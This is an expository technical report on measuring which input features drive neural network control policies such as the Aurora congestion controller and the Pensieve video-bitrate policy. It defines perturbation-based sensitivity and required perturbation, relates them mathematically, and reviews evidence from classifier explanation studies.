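# Measuring which input features drive a neural network control policy: importance and sensitivity by perturbation

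## Control policies, their inputs and the two questions

A control policy is a function that takes measurements of a system and returns an action to apply to it. Many recent policies are neural networks, which are functions with thousands of adjustable weights. *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking* (Zangooei, Weil and colleagues, 2026) describes how computer networking researchers have trained such networks to set sending rates, pick video quality, schedule jobs and share out radio capacity. An engineer can tell little from the weights about which measurements drive a given action. Perturbation analysis investigates this by changing one measurement, holding the others fixed, and comparing the new output with the old.

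Each input variable of a policy is a feature, and the base input is the set of feature values before any shift. An analyst can also shift several features together as a feature group, such as all the latency readings from the last few seconds. The analysis begins after training, when the weights are fixed and the same input always gives the same output.

### From features to an action

A continuous action is a number from a range, such as how much to raise a sending rate. A discrete action is one item from a short list, such as one of six video qualities. The network's last layer, called the output layer, depends on which kind of action the policy produces.

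For discrete actions, the output layer usually produces one score per action. The softmax function turns the scores z₁, …, zₘ into positive probabilities, pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). The training program draws actions at random from these probabilities so that it tries alternatives. Zangooei and colleagues note that deployed policies commonly take the most probable action every time. Softmax preserves order, so this is the action with the highest score. For continuous actions, the output layer typically gives the mean of a normal distribution and sometimes its spread. Analysts usually study the mean.

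A score or a mean changes gradually as a feature changes, but a discrete action changes abruptly. A small increase in a reading may shift all six scores without changing which is highest, so the action stays the same. A slightly larger increase may lift the second-highest score above the highest, which changes the action.

Most networks in this field have a stack of layers of the same form between input and output. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds constants, and passes each result through an activation function. The usual choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A network of these units is piecewise linear. As long as the same units are active and the rest output zero, the network's output is a weighted sum of the input features plus a constant. The slope can change where a unit switches on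 or off, but the function is continuous.

A toy network with one feature and two units shows why this matters:

N(x) = 2·max(0, x − 1) − max(0, x − 3)

Its output is flat below x = 1, rises with slope 2 between 1 and 3, and rises with slope 1 above 3. From x = 0, a shift of 0.5 doesn't change the output, and raising it by 1 takes a shift of 1.5. From x = 2, a shift of 0.5 raises the output by 1. The feature can affect the output from x = 0 even though the slope there is zero, so judging by the slope alone would make the feature seem irrelevant. A real policy has the same geometry in many dimensions, with a separate slope for each feature in each region.

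The linear pieces are also convenient for verifiers, which are programs that either prove a statement about a network's outputs for every input in a region or return a counterexample. Many verifiers cannot handle smooth activation functions such as the hyperbolic tangent (tanh).

### Training without correct answers

Reinforcement learning produces these policies by trial and error. At each step, the policy receives the current state and returns an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward. Training adjusts the policy's weights to maximise the expected sum of rewards, E[Σₜ γᵗ rₜ], where the discount factor γ, a number just below 1, makes later rewards count for less. In one widely used family of methods, training raises the probability of actions that led to better results than the policy's average and lowers that of the others.

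The designer specifies a reward but no list of correct actions. In supervised learning, a labelled data set gives the expected output for a wide range of inputs, so anyone can check the network against it. Zangooei and colleagues point out that a reinforcement-learned policy has no such reference, because nobody knows the best action in a given state before training, and that a high total reward doesn't show that any single decision was right. An engineer judging a decision therefore has to compare it with expectations from the field (for instance, more packet loss should not raise the sending rate) or, as perturbation measures do, with the policy's output at a nearby input.

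### Aurora and Pensieve

Two controllers recur in this literature, one with a continuous action and one with a discrete action. Both use small networks and input features that an engineer can name.

Aurora sets the rate at which a computer sends data over the internet. Many senders share each link, typically with no explicit information about its capacity or about one another, so a sender has to infer congestion from the acknowledgements it receives. In *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Perspective on Internet Congestion Control*, Jay, Rotman and colleagues (2019) divide time into short intervals, keep the rate constant within each, and compute three statistics per interval. They chose ratios and trends over absolute values such as milliseconds of delay, because absolute values differ between connections for reasons unrelated to congestion. The paper calls one of the statistics the latency gradient,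 but in their presentation slides Jay and colleagues called it latency inflation, which is now the usual name.

Pensieve selects video quality for a streaming service, which cuts each video into chunks of about four seconds and stores each chunk at several bit rates. After each download, the policy picks the next chunk's bit rate from six options: 300, 750, 1,200, 1,850, 2,850 or 4,300 kilobits per second (kbps). Mao, Netravali and Alizadeh trained the policy in a simulator that simulates 100 hours of video downloads in ten minutes (*Neural Adaptive Video Streaming with Pensieve*, 2017).

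| Controller | Feature group | Features | Meaning | Usual values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Latency inflation | 10 | How fast packet delay is rising or falling | Near 0 on a steady path, positive while queues fill |
| Aurora | Latency ratio | 10 | Mean delay in the interval, divided by the lowest mean delay on the connection so far | From 1 upwards; about 1.00 to 1.01 when queues are almost empty |
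| Aurora | Send ratio | 10 | Packets sent, divided by packets acknowledged | 1 with no loss, 2 when half the packets go unacknowledged |
| Pensieve | Previous bit rate | 1 | Rate of the last chunk | 300 to 4,300 kbps |
| Pensieve | Throughput | 8 | Measured network speed for each of the last eight chunks | Above 0.2 megabits per second; training traces average under 6 |
| Pensieve | Download time | 8 | Time that each of those chunks took | From a fraction of a second to over a minute |
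| Pensieve | Buffer | 1 | Seconds of video downloaded and not yet played | 0 to 60 |
| Pensieve | Chunks remaining | 1 | Chunks left in the video | Up to 48 |
| Pensieve | Next chunk sizes | 6 | Size of the next chunk at each bit rate | Roughly 0.15 to 2.15 megabytes |

The download times and chunk sizes in the table can be calculated from the other figures. For example, a four-second chunk at 4,300 kbps is about 17 megabits, which takes 86 seconds to download at the slowest network speed in the training data.

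Yang, Zheng and Chen (2024), in *Verification and Interpretation-Driven Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework*, analyse the version of Aurora whose 30 features are the three statistics for each of the last ten intervals. The send ratio cannot fall below 1, which they remark would mean that more packets had arrived than the sender had sent. They use values from 2 to 100 to represent heavy loss. Jay and colleagues trained the policy with random loss of at most 5 percent, which on its own gives a send ratio of about 1.05, so random loss alone never produced most of the values above 1 in training.

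Aurora outputs a single number a, the mean of a normal distribution. If a is positive, the sender multiplies its rate by 1 + αa; if a is negative, it divides the rate by 1 − αa. Jay and colleagues set α to 0.025, so an output of 1 raises the rate by 2.5 percent and an output of −1 cuts it by about 2.4 percent. A perturbation that changes the output by 0.1 therefore changes the sending rate by only about a quarter of a percent. The reward in training was 10 times throughput (packets per second), minus 1,000 times latency (seconds), minus 2,000 times the share of packets lost.

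More than one network is called Aurora. The original has two hidden layers of 32 and 16 units with tanh activations. Zangooei and colleagues use a retrained one with three hidden layers of 128 units, ReLU activations and only three intervals of history, for nine features in all. They also replace the send ratio with its inverse, the share of packets acknowledged, so a fixed shift in this feature corresponds to a different change in packet loss. When loss rises from zero to 50 percent, the send ratio rises by 1 and the acknowledgment ratio falls by 0.5. When loss rises from 50 to 99 percent, the send ratio rises by 98 and the acknowledgment ratio falls by 0.49.

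Pensieve outputs six probabilities, one for each bit rate. Its reward adds up the quality of the chunks and subtracts penalties for stalled playback and for changes in quality. *Cracking Open the Black Box* (Dethise, Canini and Kandula, 2019) describes a client that samples the bit rate at random according to the probabilities, whereas Zangooei and colleagues take the most probable one. In practice the two methods usually choose the same bit rate. When Dethise and colleagues ran the trained policy on its test traces, the leading bit rate had a probability above 0.95 in 77 percent of decisions and below 0.5 in fewer than 1 percent.

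### How far, and how much

A home heating controller might set the boiler's power using two temperature sensors, one in the living room that reads 20 degrees and one outdoors that reads 5 degrees. To find out which reading affects the power more, the owner can ask either of two questions. The first is how far each reading would have to change before the power changed by a kilowatt. The answer might be half a degree for the indoor reading and eight degrees for the outdoor one. The second is how much the power could change if a sensor were wrong by up to two degrees. The answer might be three kilowatts for the indoor sensor and 200 watts for the outdoor one.

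A feature's required perturbation is how far it must drift to change the output, and the smaller this is, the more important the feature. A feature's sensitivity is the largest change in output that shifting it by up to a fixed amount can cause. Yang and colleagues asked both questions about Aurora, crediting the sensitivity question to Dethise and colleagues and the importance question to a 2018 survey of explanation methods by Guidotti and colleagues. In the heating example, the indoor sensor ranks first on both measures. The two rankings can differ, because a feature may need only a small drift to change the output yet have only a small effect on it. The formulas show when this happens.

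Shifting inputs to rank them is much older than reinforcement-learned controllers. Engineers have long used sensitivity analysis to learn how much the result of a calculation depends on each parameter. For neural networks, Barbot and Gatti (2022), in *Unsupervised learning for structure detection in plastically deformed crystals*, credit the input perturbation method to Yao and colleagues (1998), Scardi and Harding (1999), Gevrey and colleagues (2003) and Olden and colleagues (2004). Barbot and Gatti raise one input of a trained network by 10 percent, keep the others fixed, and record how much the network's error grows. An input's relative importance is its share of the total growth in error over all inputs. Measuring the error requires a correct output, which Barbot and Gatti have because they trained their network to reproduce its own input. A control policy has no correct output to compare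 against, so the measures for policies use the output at the base input instead. They record how far the action moves, but not whether the new action is better.

Both measures are calculated at a single base input, so they explain one decision at a time. Describing the whole policy takes a further step, commonly averaging over many decisions, which can hide large differences between them. Dethise and colleagues estimated the weight of each feature in each of Pensieve's decisions on the test traces. On average, the buffer ranked second among all 25 features, but its level had only a little influence when the buffer held 16 to 20 seconds of video. The buffer therefore matters to the policy overall but has little effect on many of its decisions. Zangooei and colleagues avoid averaging by using a verifier to check whether a bound on the change in output holds at every base input in a region.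 A proof that it holds covers even the rare cases in that region, but it doesn't rank the features.

Explaining an output is also different from explaining performance. A network that returned the same action for every input would have zero sensitivity to every feature but be useless as a controller, a point Zangooei and colleagues make about robustness checks in general. An action can also change with little effect on performance. Dethise and colleagues found that Pensieve hardly ever selects 1,200 kbps, even on a connection with exactly that capacity. It alternates between other rates whose average comes close, and the loss in reward is no worse there than at other speeds. To measure performance directly, they replaced features with their average values and recorded the quality of the resulting video, which stayed very close to normal with only three features left intact.

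The length of Aurora's history shows that the two kinds of claim are easy to confuse. Jay and colleagues trained versions with between one and ten intervals of history, and a version with two eventually earned about as much reward as the version with ten. A designer can conclude that the older readings are unnecessary, but not that the ten-interval policy is unaffected by them. Training may well have given them weight, and only shifting those readings in that particular network would show whether it did.

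## How the two measures are defined and related

A few symbols make the two questions exact. Let N be the policy's network, x₀ the base input and d a distance between two outputs. For a single number such as Aurora's output, d is the absolute difference. Let uⱼ be the vector with 1 in position j and zeros elsewhere, so that x₀ + δuⱼ is the base input with feature j shifted by δ and every other feature unchanged. The sensitivity of feature j to shifts of size up to e is

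Sⱼ(e) = max { d(N(x₀ + δuⱼ), N(x₀)) : −e ≤ δ ≤ e }

and its required perturbation for a change of t, where t is above zero, is

Rⱼ(t) = min { e ≥ 0 : Sⱼ(e) ≥ t }

If no shift of feature j changes the output by t, Rⱼ(t) is infinite. Yang and colleagues report the reciprocal, 1/Rⱼ(t), as the importance score, so more important features score higher and a feature that cannot produce the change scores zero.

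The maximum covers every shift between −e and e because the largest shift may not have the largest effect. Suppose raising a reading by 1 increases the output by 3, but raising it by 2 leaves the output unchanged. The sensitivity at size 2 is then at least 3, but testing only a shift of 2 would show no change. Both definitions also work for a feature group if each feature can shift by up to e.

The body of Yang and colleagues' paper defines sensitivity as a minimum distance over breakpoints, which are the parameter values where a verifier's result switches between proven and falsified. Their appendix defines it as the maximum given above. The two definitions match if the minimum means the smallest bound on the deviation that the verifier can prove, because the smallest bound that covers every deviation is the largest deviation. Their formula for importance requires every input in the permitted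 range to change the output, which is impossible because the range includes the base input. Their explanation in words requires only that some input changes the output, and this report uses that definition.

### One curve for both measures

As e grows, the maximum runs over more shifts, so Sⱼ(e) can rise or stay level but never fall. It starts at zero, and if the network is continuous it has no jumps. The graph of Sⱼ(e) against e is the feature's response curve. To find the sensitivity, pick a size on the horizontal axis and read off the height of the curve. To find the required perturbation, pick a height and read off the size at which the curve first reaches it. In symbols,

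Rⱼ(t) ≤ e exactly when Sⱼ(e) ≥ t.

If Sⱼ(e) ≥ t, then e is one of the sizes that can change the output by t. Rⱼ(t) is the smallest such size, so it is at most e. Conversely, if Rⱼ(t) ≤ e, then Sⱼ(e) ≥ t, because Sⱼ is at least t at Rⱼ(t) and never decreases.

Because the curve is continuous, a smallest such size exists. If the curve jumped immediately after e = 0.5, every size above 0.5 might change the output by t while 0.5 did not, and the equivalence would fail at that point. Mathematicians call two functions related in this way generalised inverses. Wacker (2023), in *Please, not another note about Generalized Inverses*, proves the equivalence for any non-decreasing function that has no jump immediately after a point. One example pairs the share of adults who are no taller than a given height with the height that a given share of adults do not exceed.

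Wacker also proves that a flat stretch in one function corresponds to a jump in the other. Take the earlier toy network, N(x) = 2·max(0, x − 1) − max(0, x − 3). From x = 0, its response curve is the graph of N, which is flat until e = 1, so the perturbation required to change the output by t is 1 + t/2 for 0 < t ≤ 4. This approaches 1 as t approaches zero, so any change in the output requires a shift of more than 1.

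Because of this equivalence, one test input bounds both measures. If an engineer finds that shifting a feature by 0.3 changes the output by 0.2, the sensitivity at 0.3 is at least 0.2 and the required perturbation for 0.2 is at most 0.3. A search that misses the worst shift will underestimate sensitivity and overestimate the required perturbation. A program that computes sensitivity can also find the required perturbation by bisection, repeatedly trying a size, checking whether the sensitivity reaches t, and halving the remaining interval. Ten rounds narrow the interval by a factor of about a thousand.

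Researchers who test image classifiers use the same pair of problems. Their tests, called attacks, search for a small change to an image that makes the classifier choose the wrong class. *AttackBench* (2024) distinguishes fixed-budget attacks, which make the classifier's error as large as possible within a limit on the size of the change, from minimum-norm attacks, which find the smallest change that causes a misclassification. It describes the minimum-norm problem as harder, since the search has to both find a misclassified image and shrink the change. But Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) show in *Adversarial Frontiers* that one round of minimum-norm attacks gives the accuracy under every limit, because the accuracy under a given limit is the share of images whose smallest successful change exceeds it.

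### When the rankings agree

Feature 1 is more important than feature 2 at threshold t if R₁(t) < R₂(t), and more sensitive at size e if S₁(e) > S₂(e). If feature 1 has the higher response curve at every size above zero, both measures rank it above feature 2 for every e and t, except that the two tie on importance at a threshold neither can reach. At size R₂(t), where feature 2 first reaches t, feature 1's curve is already above t. Because that curve rises continuously from zero, it must have reached t at a smaller size. *Second-Order Coding Rates for Channels with State* (2013), a paper on information theory, includes a lemma for the general case, that the higher of two non-decreasing functions has the lower inverse.

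Even if the curves cross, comparing the required perturbations at a single value of t shows which feature is more sensitive over a range of perturbation sizes. Suppose that R₁(t) < R₂(t), and let e be any size with R₁(t) ≤ e < R₂(t). By the equivalence, S₁(e) ≥ t and S₂(e) < t, so feature 1 is more sensitive at every size in that interval. At e = R₂(t), feature 2's curve reaches t and feature 1's is at least as high. The two measures can therefore rank the features differently only at sizes below R₁(t) or above R₂(t).

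For the heating controller, the sensitivity ranking follows from the importance ranking. The indoor sensor, which ranked first on importance, was certain to rank first on sensitivity too, because the owner's two-degree limit for sensor errors lies between the half-degree and eight-degree shifts that changed the power by a kilowatt. If the limit were a tenth of a degree or 15 degrees, the owner would have to check which sensor ranked first on sensitivity.

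Conversely, if S₁(e) > S₂(e) at one size e, feature 1 is more important at every threshold above S₂(e) and up to S₁(e). The heating sensors have sensitivities of three kilowatts and 200 watts, so the sensor with the higher sensitivity is more important at every threshold between those values.

When the measures disagree, the reason depends on how e compares with the required perturbations, R₁(t) and R₂(t). If e is smaller than both, neither feature can change the output by t, so the sensitivity ranking compares changes too small to meet the change criterion. If e is larger than both, each feature can pass the threshold, and the sensitivity ranking compares how far past it they go. A wide gap between R₁(t) and R₂(t) leaves less room for disagreement, which could be one reason a study such as Yang and colleagues' work on Aurora finds the same feature first on both measures.

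### Curves that cross

A small network with two features is enough to make the rankings disagree:

f(x₁, x₂) = 4·max(0, x₁) − 4·max(0, x₁ − 0.1) + x₂

At the base input x₁ = 0, x₂ = 0, the output is zero. Raising x₁ increases the output with slope 4 until x₁ reaches 0.1, after which the two units cancel each other's growth and the output stays at 0.4. Lowering x₁ has no effect. Shifting x₂ changes the output by the size of the shift. The response curves are therefore S₁(e) = min(4e, 0.4) and S₂(e) = e, which cross at e = 0.4.

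| Size of shift, e | S₁(e) | S₂(e) | More sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.05 | Feature 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | Feature 1 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | Tie |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | Feature 2 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 1 | Feature 2 |

At a threshold of 0.2, feature 1 needs a shift of 0.05 and feature 2 needs 0.2, so feature 1 is more important. Feature 1 must also have the higher sensitivity for shifts from 0.05 up to 0.2, by the argument above, and its lead continues until 0.4. An analyst who used shifts of 0.5 would rank feature 2 first. At a threshold of 0.6, no shift of feature 1 is enough and feature 2 needs 0.6, so feature 2 is more important, even though sensitivity measured with shifts of 0.2 would rank feature 1 first.

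Each ranking is correct for the e and t that produced it. Feature 1 has a strong effect that soon levels off, so it matters more to an engineer worried about small measurement noise. Feature 2's effect is weak but has no upper limit, so it matters more to one worried about a broken sensor.

Crossing curves are common among image classifiers. Scionis and colleagues compared models with defences against attack, which researchers usually rank by accuracy at one standard size of perturbation. When they varied that size, nearly every defence changed rank. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, 17 defences moved at least five places, and on the larger ImageNet collection all ten models moved at least two. These curves describe whole models rather than features of one policy, so the numbers don't apply to features, but ranking features at a single size has the same problem.

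Scionis and colleagues respond by scoring each defence on the area between its curve and the best accuracy that any model reaches at each perturbation size. An analyst could similarly rank features by the area under their response curves. However, an accuracy curve ends where accuracy reaches zero, while a response curve may rise forever, so the analyst has to choose the largest perturbation size to include. The ranking can depend on that choice. In the two-feature example, feature 1 has the larger area if the range stops below about 0.75, and feature 2 has the larger area if it stops later.

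*Impact Range Assessment (IRA)* (You, Tulpan and colleagues, 2026) sweeps one input across its whole observed range while holding the others fixed, and takes the highest prediction minus the lowest, averaged over a sample of base inputs. If the sweep includes the base input, this range is between one and two times the largest deviation from the base output, so it is close to a sensitivity at a very large perturbation size.

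Their results show the risk of such large shifts. They trained five kinds of model to predict house values in California. Median income had the largest effect in the two tree-based models, at a little over $300,000. In the neural network, the average number of rooms had the largest effect, at $3,448,000. This is probably because a random forest averages house values from the training data and cannot predict outside their range, while the linear pieces of a neural network can extend well beyond it. Sweeping the number of rooms across its whole range pairs extreme room counts with otherwise ordinary districts, and the network's output for these combinations may bear little relation to its usual predictions.

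### Small shifts, slopes and bounds

At very small sizes, both measures reduce to the slope of the network. If N has a single output and is differentiable at x₀, then

N(x₀ + δuⱼ) − N(x₀) ≈ δ · ∂N/∂xⱼ

with an error that shrinks faster than δ. Dividing the sensitivity by the size gives Sⱼ(e)/e, which approaches |∂N/∂xⱼ| as e goes to zero. If the slope is not zero, t/Rⱼ(t) approaches the same number as t goes to zero. Features with different slopes therefore rank in the same order on both measures once e and t are small enough. In a ReLU network, the formula Sⱼ(e) = e · |∂N/∂xⱼ| is exact as long as every shift up to e stays within one linear piece.

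Two papers on adversarial examples derive this limit for shifts of all inputs at once. *Perturbation Analysis of Learning Algorithms* (2018) uses a linear approximation of the network to find both the largest change that a perturbation of limited size can cause and the smallest perturbation that changes the classifier's output. The two solutions align with the gradient (the list of all partial derivatives) and differ only in length. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) shows that the largest increase in the classifier's error that a small perturbation can cause is the size of the perturbation times a norm of the gradient. If every feature can shift by up to e, that norm is the sum of the absolute slopes, so two features with slopes 3 and −4 can together move an output by up to 7e.

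At a corner between linear pieces, the limit is the steeper of the two slopes. The two-feature network has a corner at the origin, where the slope in x₁ is 0 to the left and 4 to the right, so S₁(e)/e is 4. Software that computes gradients has to use a single value at a corner, usually 0 for ReLU. It would then give feature 1 a gradient of zero at the origin, where small shifts of feature 1 have the most effect.

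A zero gradient can be misleading even away from a corner, as it was for the toy network at x = 0. This also happens with smooth functions such as x², which has zero slope at x = 0 but changes as soon as x moves in either direction. A feature is irrelevant at a base input only if its response curve is zero over the entire range of shifts considered, and the slope at one point cannot establish that.

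*NeuralSens* (Pizarroso, Portela and Muñoz, 2022) describes software that defines sensitivity by partial derivatives, and cites several researchers who defend derivatives as a way to identify irrelevant inputs. The software computes the derivative at every sample in a data set and reports the mean, standard deviation and root mean square. Using many samples is safer than using one. If a feature has a slope of 1 at half the samples and −1 at the other half, the mean is zero but the other two statistics are 1. All three are still zero if every logged sample lies in a region where the network's output is flat, and a control policy may well receive inputs outside that region. Derivatives also depend on each feature's units, so Pizarroso and colleagues recommend normalising the inputs.

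Slopes can still give a guarantee in one direction. Let Lⱼ be a Lipschitz constant for feature j, which is a number that the slope in xⱼ never exceeds in absolute value over the shifts considered. A shift of size e then changes the output by at most Lⱼ · e, so

Sⱼ(e) ≤ Lⱼ · e and Rⱼ(t) ≥ t/Lⱼ.

For feature 1 in the example, the steepest slope is 4. The bound for t = 0.2 is 0.05, which is exactly the shift needed. The bound for t = 0.6 is 0.15, but no shift in feature 1 is enough to reach that threshold. Ranking features by Lⱼ would put feature 1 first at every threshold, including those it can never reach.

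The steepest slope of a large network is hard to compute. For a ReLU network, a substitute that is easier to compute multiplies the absolute weights along each path from the feature to the output and adds up the products. For feature 1 this gives 4 + 4 = 8, because the sum ignores that the two units have opposing effects. The bound for t = 0.2 falls to 0.025, which is still valid but only half the true value. In a network with many layers, ignoring such cancellations can make the bound far too low to be useful.

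Gradients can be useful even when they are unreliable, if they only determine the order in which features are considered. *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (2026) sorts a classifier's inputs by absolute partial derivative, then uses a verifier with a binary search along the sorted list to find a set of important features. A misleading gradient can misplace a feature in the list and lead to a poorer set, but the proof about that set doesn't depend on the gradient being right.

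### Evidence from classifiers

Most experiments that compare the two ideas use classifiers. A classifier's output is one of several classes, so the required perturbation is the smallest shift that changes the class, and there is no threshold to vary. Researchers usually compare this shift with how far a class score moves when they alter a feature. The proofs above connect two readings of the same response curve, but they do not cover methods that replace features with fixed values or average over many inputs. The experiments show how large a difference these methods can make.

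Hsieh, Yeh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis*, measure the smallest perturbation to a set of features that changes the predicted class while all other features stay fixed. To test a ranking of features, they perturb the top feature, then the top two together, and so on, and plot the smallest successful perturbation at each step. A good ranking puts the influential features first, so the area under this curve is small. They also run the reverse test, in which they fix the top features and perturb the rest. Under a good ranking, the class is then hard to change. Their method, Greedy-AS, builds a ranking to do well on these tests. At each step, it adds the feature that helps most on average when combined with random sets of the features not yet chosen.

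They tried nine ways of ranking features on handwritten digits (MNIST), photographs (ImageNet) and questions from Yahoo! Answers, with 100 random examples for each result. They also scored the same rankings on a deletion test, which replaces the top features with random values and records the score of the predicted class. The table gives the areas for five of the methods. Smaller areas are better throughout, and they are comparable only within a column.

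| Ranking method | Smallest perturbation: MNIST | ImageNet | Yahoo! | Deletion: MNIST | ImageNet | Yahoo! |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy-AS | 82.81 | 43.97 | 2.41 | 94.24 | 219.52 | 1.56 |
| Gradient | 91.72 | 45.53 | 2.91 | 153.58 | 276.78 | 2.57 |
| SHAP | 101.49 | 60.02 | 3.34 | 213.32 | 143.27 | 2.23 |
| Leave-one-out | 104.38 | 58.46 | 4.04 | 274.77 | 290.10 | 2.07 |
| Random order | 193.75 | 56.11 | 7.64 | 312.07 | 314.82 | 2.63 |

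Leave-one-out sets one feature to zero and measures the change in the score. SHAP averages a feature's contribution over many combinations of the other features, some present and some replaced by a reference value, which was zero here.

Greedy-AS had the best area for the smallest perturbation on all three data sets, as expected, because it optimises that quantity. It also had the best deletion result on two of the three, and the best result on all three in an insertion test, which starts with every feature replaced and restores the top ones first. So a ranking by required perturbation also did well on tests of output change, which it was not designed for. The exception was deletion on ImageNet, where SHAP did better than all eight other methods, despite doing slightly worse than a random order on the smallest perturbation. Hsieh and colleagues suspect that SHAP picked out pixels that disrupt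 the classifier but mean nothing to a person. Rankings that do this are known to score well on the deletion test.

The plain gradient came close to Greedy-AS on the smallest perturbation, although researchers generally treat it as a crude baseline. Hsieh and colleagues suggest that it benefits from having no reference value. Another possible reason is that these attacks look for small shifts, for which the slope determines both measures.

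Replacing a feature with a reference value causes problems because the size of the change depends on the feature's current value. If the reference is black, a white pixel changes a lot and a black one doesn't change at all, so explanations can miss a dark dog. When Hsieh and colleagues varied the reference in the insertion and deletion tests, SHAP, which used a reference of zero, did much better when the test's reference was also close to zero. Sensitivity as defined above gives every feature the same perturbation limit, whatever its current value.

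Mothilal, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, found much less agreement. They compared two attribution methods, SHAP and LIME, with two methods that generate counterfactuals, which are altered inputs that the classifier assigns to a different class. LIME fits a linear model to the classifier's outputs on random inputs near the base input and uses the coefficients as scores. For the counterfactual methods, they ranked features by how often each one differed from its original value.

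Their small worked example shows that such a count is not a required perturbation, because it leaves out how far a feature moved. A classifier returns 1 if 0.45x₁ + 0.1x₂ is at least 0.5, and both features start at 1. The sum is 0.55, so changing the output takes a drop of just over 0.11 in x₁ or just over 0.5 in x₂. These required perturbations differ by a factor of 4.5, the ratio of the coefficients, so importance and sensitivity agree, as they must when the underlying score has straight response curves. But a counterfactual that lowers x₂ to 0.49 adds as much to the count for x₂ as one that lowers x₁ to 0.88 adds to the count for x₁.

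Mothilal and colleagues searched for counterfactuals on three data sets about income and credit, using 200 test inputs from each and letting only one of the top three features from LIME or SHAP change. On German-Credit, which has 20 features, changing any one of the top features produced a counterfactual at most half the time, and often less than 30 percent of the time. Changing the other 17 features almost always produced one, but this comparison favours the lower-ranked features because all 17 could change together. In a fairer test, changing all of the top three at once worked more often than changing one, but it still failed for some inputs when the method had to produce more than one counterfactual.

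The rankings diverged most on German-Credit too. The correlation between LIME or SHAP and the counts from DiCE, one of the counterfactual methods, was below 0.25 and became negative as the number of counterfactuals grew. Two features that LIME ranked 13th and 18th were DiCE's top two for 98 percent of test inputs. But DiCE is designed to generate counterfactuals that differ from one another, which spreads the changes over more features. The other counterfactual method, which has no such rule, agreed moderately well with LIME and SHAP.

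In another case, a neural network predicted hospital admission from 222 features, and LIME and SHAP were almost uncorrelated. Both are attribution methods, so disagreement this large can't come only from the difference between counterfactuals and attribution. It also depends on how each program samples inputs and which combinations it tries. Mothilal and colleagues conclude that people should use several kinds of explanation. For the two measures defined here, the more direct lesson is to compute them from the same outputs, so that any disagreement comes from the choice of e and t.

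The counterfactual ranking in *GradCFA* (2026) had the same top feature as SHAP in all three of the paper's cases. In an obesity data set, that feature was weight, and only 18 percent of the generated counterfactuals reached the intended class when weight was fixed. Mothilal and colleagues had earlier found, however, that fixing a top feature made almost no difference on two of their three data sets. The results are compatible if one feature dominates the obesity classifier and many features can substitute for one another in the credit classifiers.

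*CID* (Conti, Parafita and Brando, 2025) generates 50 altered inputs that change the class and 50 that don't, and ranks a feature higher the less its values overlap between the two sets. Over 100 runs on the same input, its scores varied more than DiCE's because each run generates new counterfactuals. A required perturbation has one exact value at a given base input, so any variation between runs would come from the search for it.

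*FLEX* (2025) extends counterfactual rankings from single inputs to regions and whole data sets, because a feature can be decisive for one group of loan applicants and irrelevant for another. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) applies the comparison to language models that explain their own decisions. It asked models whether two database records describe the same thing, and measured how many of the features changed in a model's counterfactual were among those the model had listed as most important. Changing the prompt affected how stable the lists of important features were, but did not consistently bring them closer to the counterfactuals.

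## What counts as a change in the output

Both measures depend on d, the distance between two outputs. For a network with one output, d can be the absolute difference, but most policies allow several definitions. The choice of d and the threshold t together make up the change criterion. Two analysts who shift the same features of the same policy by the same amounts can still rank those features in opposite orders if they use different criteria.

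### Continuous actions

For a single continuous action, the main choice is the threshold, which should reflect what the action does. In Aurora, an output of 1 raises the sending rate by 2.5 percent, so an engineer who cares about changes of at least 1 percent needs a threshold of about 0.4. Physical limits also affect what counts as a change. If a boiler can deliver at most 20 kilowatts, it behaves the same way when the network's output rises from 22 to 25, so the measured change is 3 kilowatts if raw outputs are compared but zero if the limit is applied first.

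If a policy outputs several continuous actions, the changes in those actions have to be combined into one number, usually with a norm. Suppose a driving policy outputs a steering angle and an acceleration. Shifting one feature changes the steering by 5 degrees, and shifting another changes the acceleration by 2 metres per second squared. The Euclidean norm, which is the square root of the sum of squared differences, is 5 for the steering feature and 2 for the acceleration feature, so the steering feature ranks first. If the policy outputs its angle in radians, the same 5 degrees becomes 0.087 and the acceleration feature ranks first.

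Dividing each difference by the smallest change that matters for that action removes the units:

d(a, b) = maxₖ |aₖ − bₖ| / cₖ

Here cₖ is the smallest change that matters in action k. If cₖ is 2 degrees for steering and 0.5 metres per second squared for acceleration, the two features score 2.5 and 4. A score that reaches the threshold of 1 means at least one action has changed enough to matter. With a Euclidean norm instead of the maximum, several negligible changes can add up to more than 1. For example, four scaled changes of 0.6 give 1.2.

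### Discrete actions

The simplest criterion for a discrete action is whether the policy chooses a different one, so d is 1 if the actions differ and 0 if they match. The required perturbation is then the distance to the nearest switch of action. Sensitivity can only be 0 or 1, so many features get the same value. The response curve also jumps, and a smallest successful shift may not exist, because when two scores are exactly equal the action depends on how the program breaks ties. An analyst can avoid both problems by recording the margin, the original action's score minus the highest score among the others. The margin changes continuously and reaches zero where the action can switch.

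If the actions have an order, the analyst can measure a change in the output by counting levels. Pensieve's bit rates of 300 and 4,300 kbps are five levels apart. Measuring the change in kbps gives a different ranking, because one level is 450 kbps at the bottom of the list and 1,450 kbps at the top. If the actions have no order, such as which of several servers runs a job, the difference between two action numbers is meaningless because renumbering the servers would change it.

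Policies that draw actions at random call for a comparison of probabilities. Let p be the probabilities at the base input and q those after the shift. The total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute changes:

TV(p, q) = ½ Σᵢ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

It equals the largest change in the probability of any set of actions. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence uses ratios instead:

KL(p‖q) = Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

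KL divergence depends on ratios of probabilities, so it gives more weight to changes in rare actions. If a perturbation cuts a driving policy's probability of braking hard from 1 percent to 0.01 percent, the total variation is 0.0099 and the KL divergence is 0.036. If another perturbation moves the same 0.0099 of probability between two equally likely actions, the KL divergence is only about 0.0002. KL divergence therefore suits an analyst who worries about rare emergency actions. Its value changes when the two distributions are swapped, so a report should state their order.

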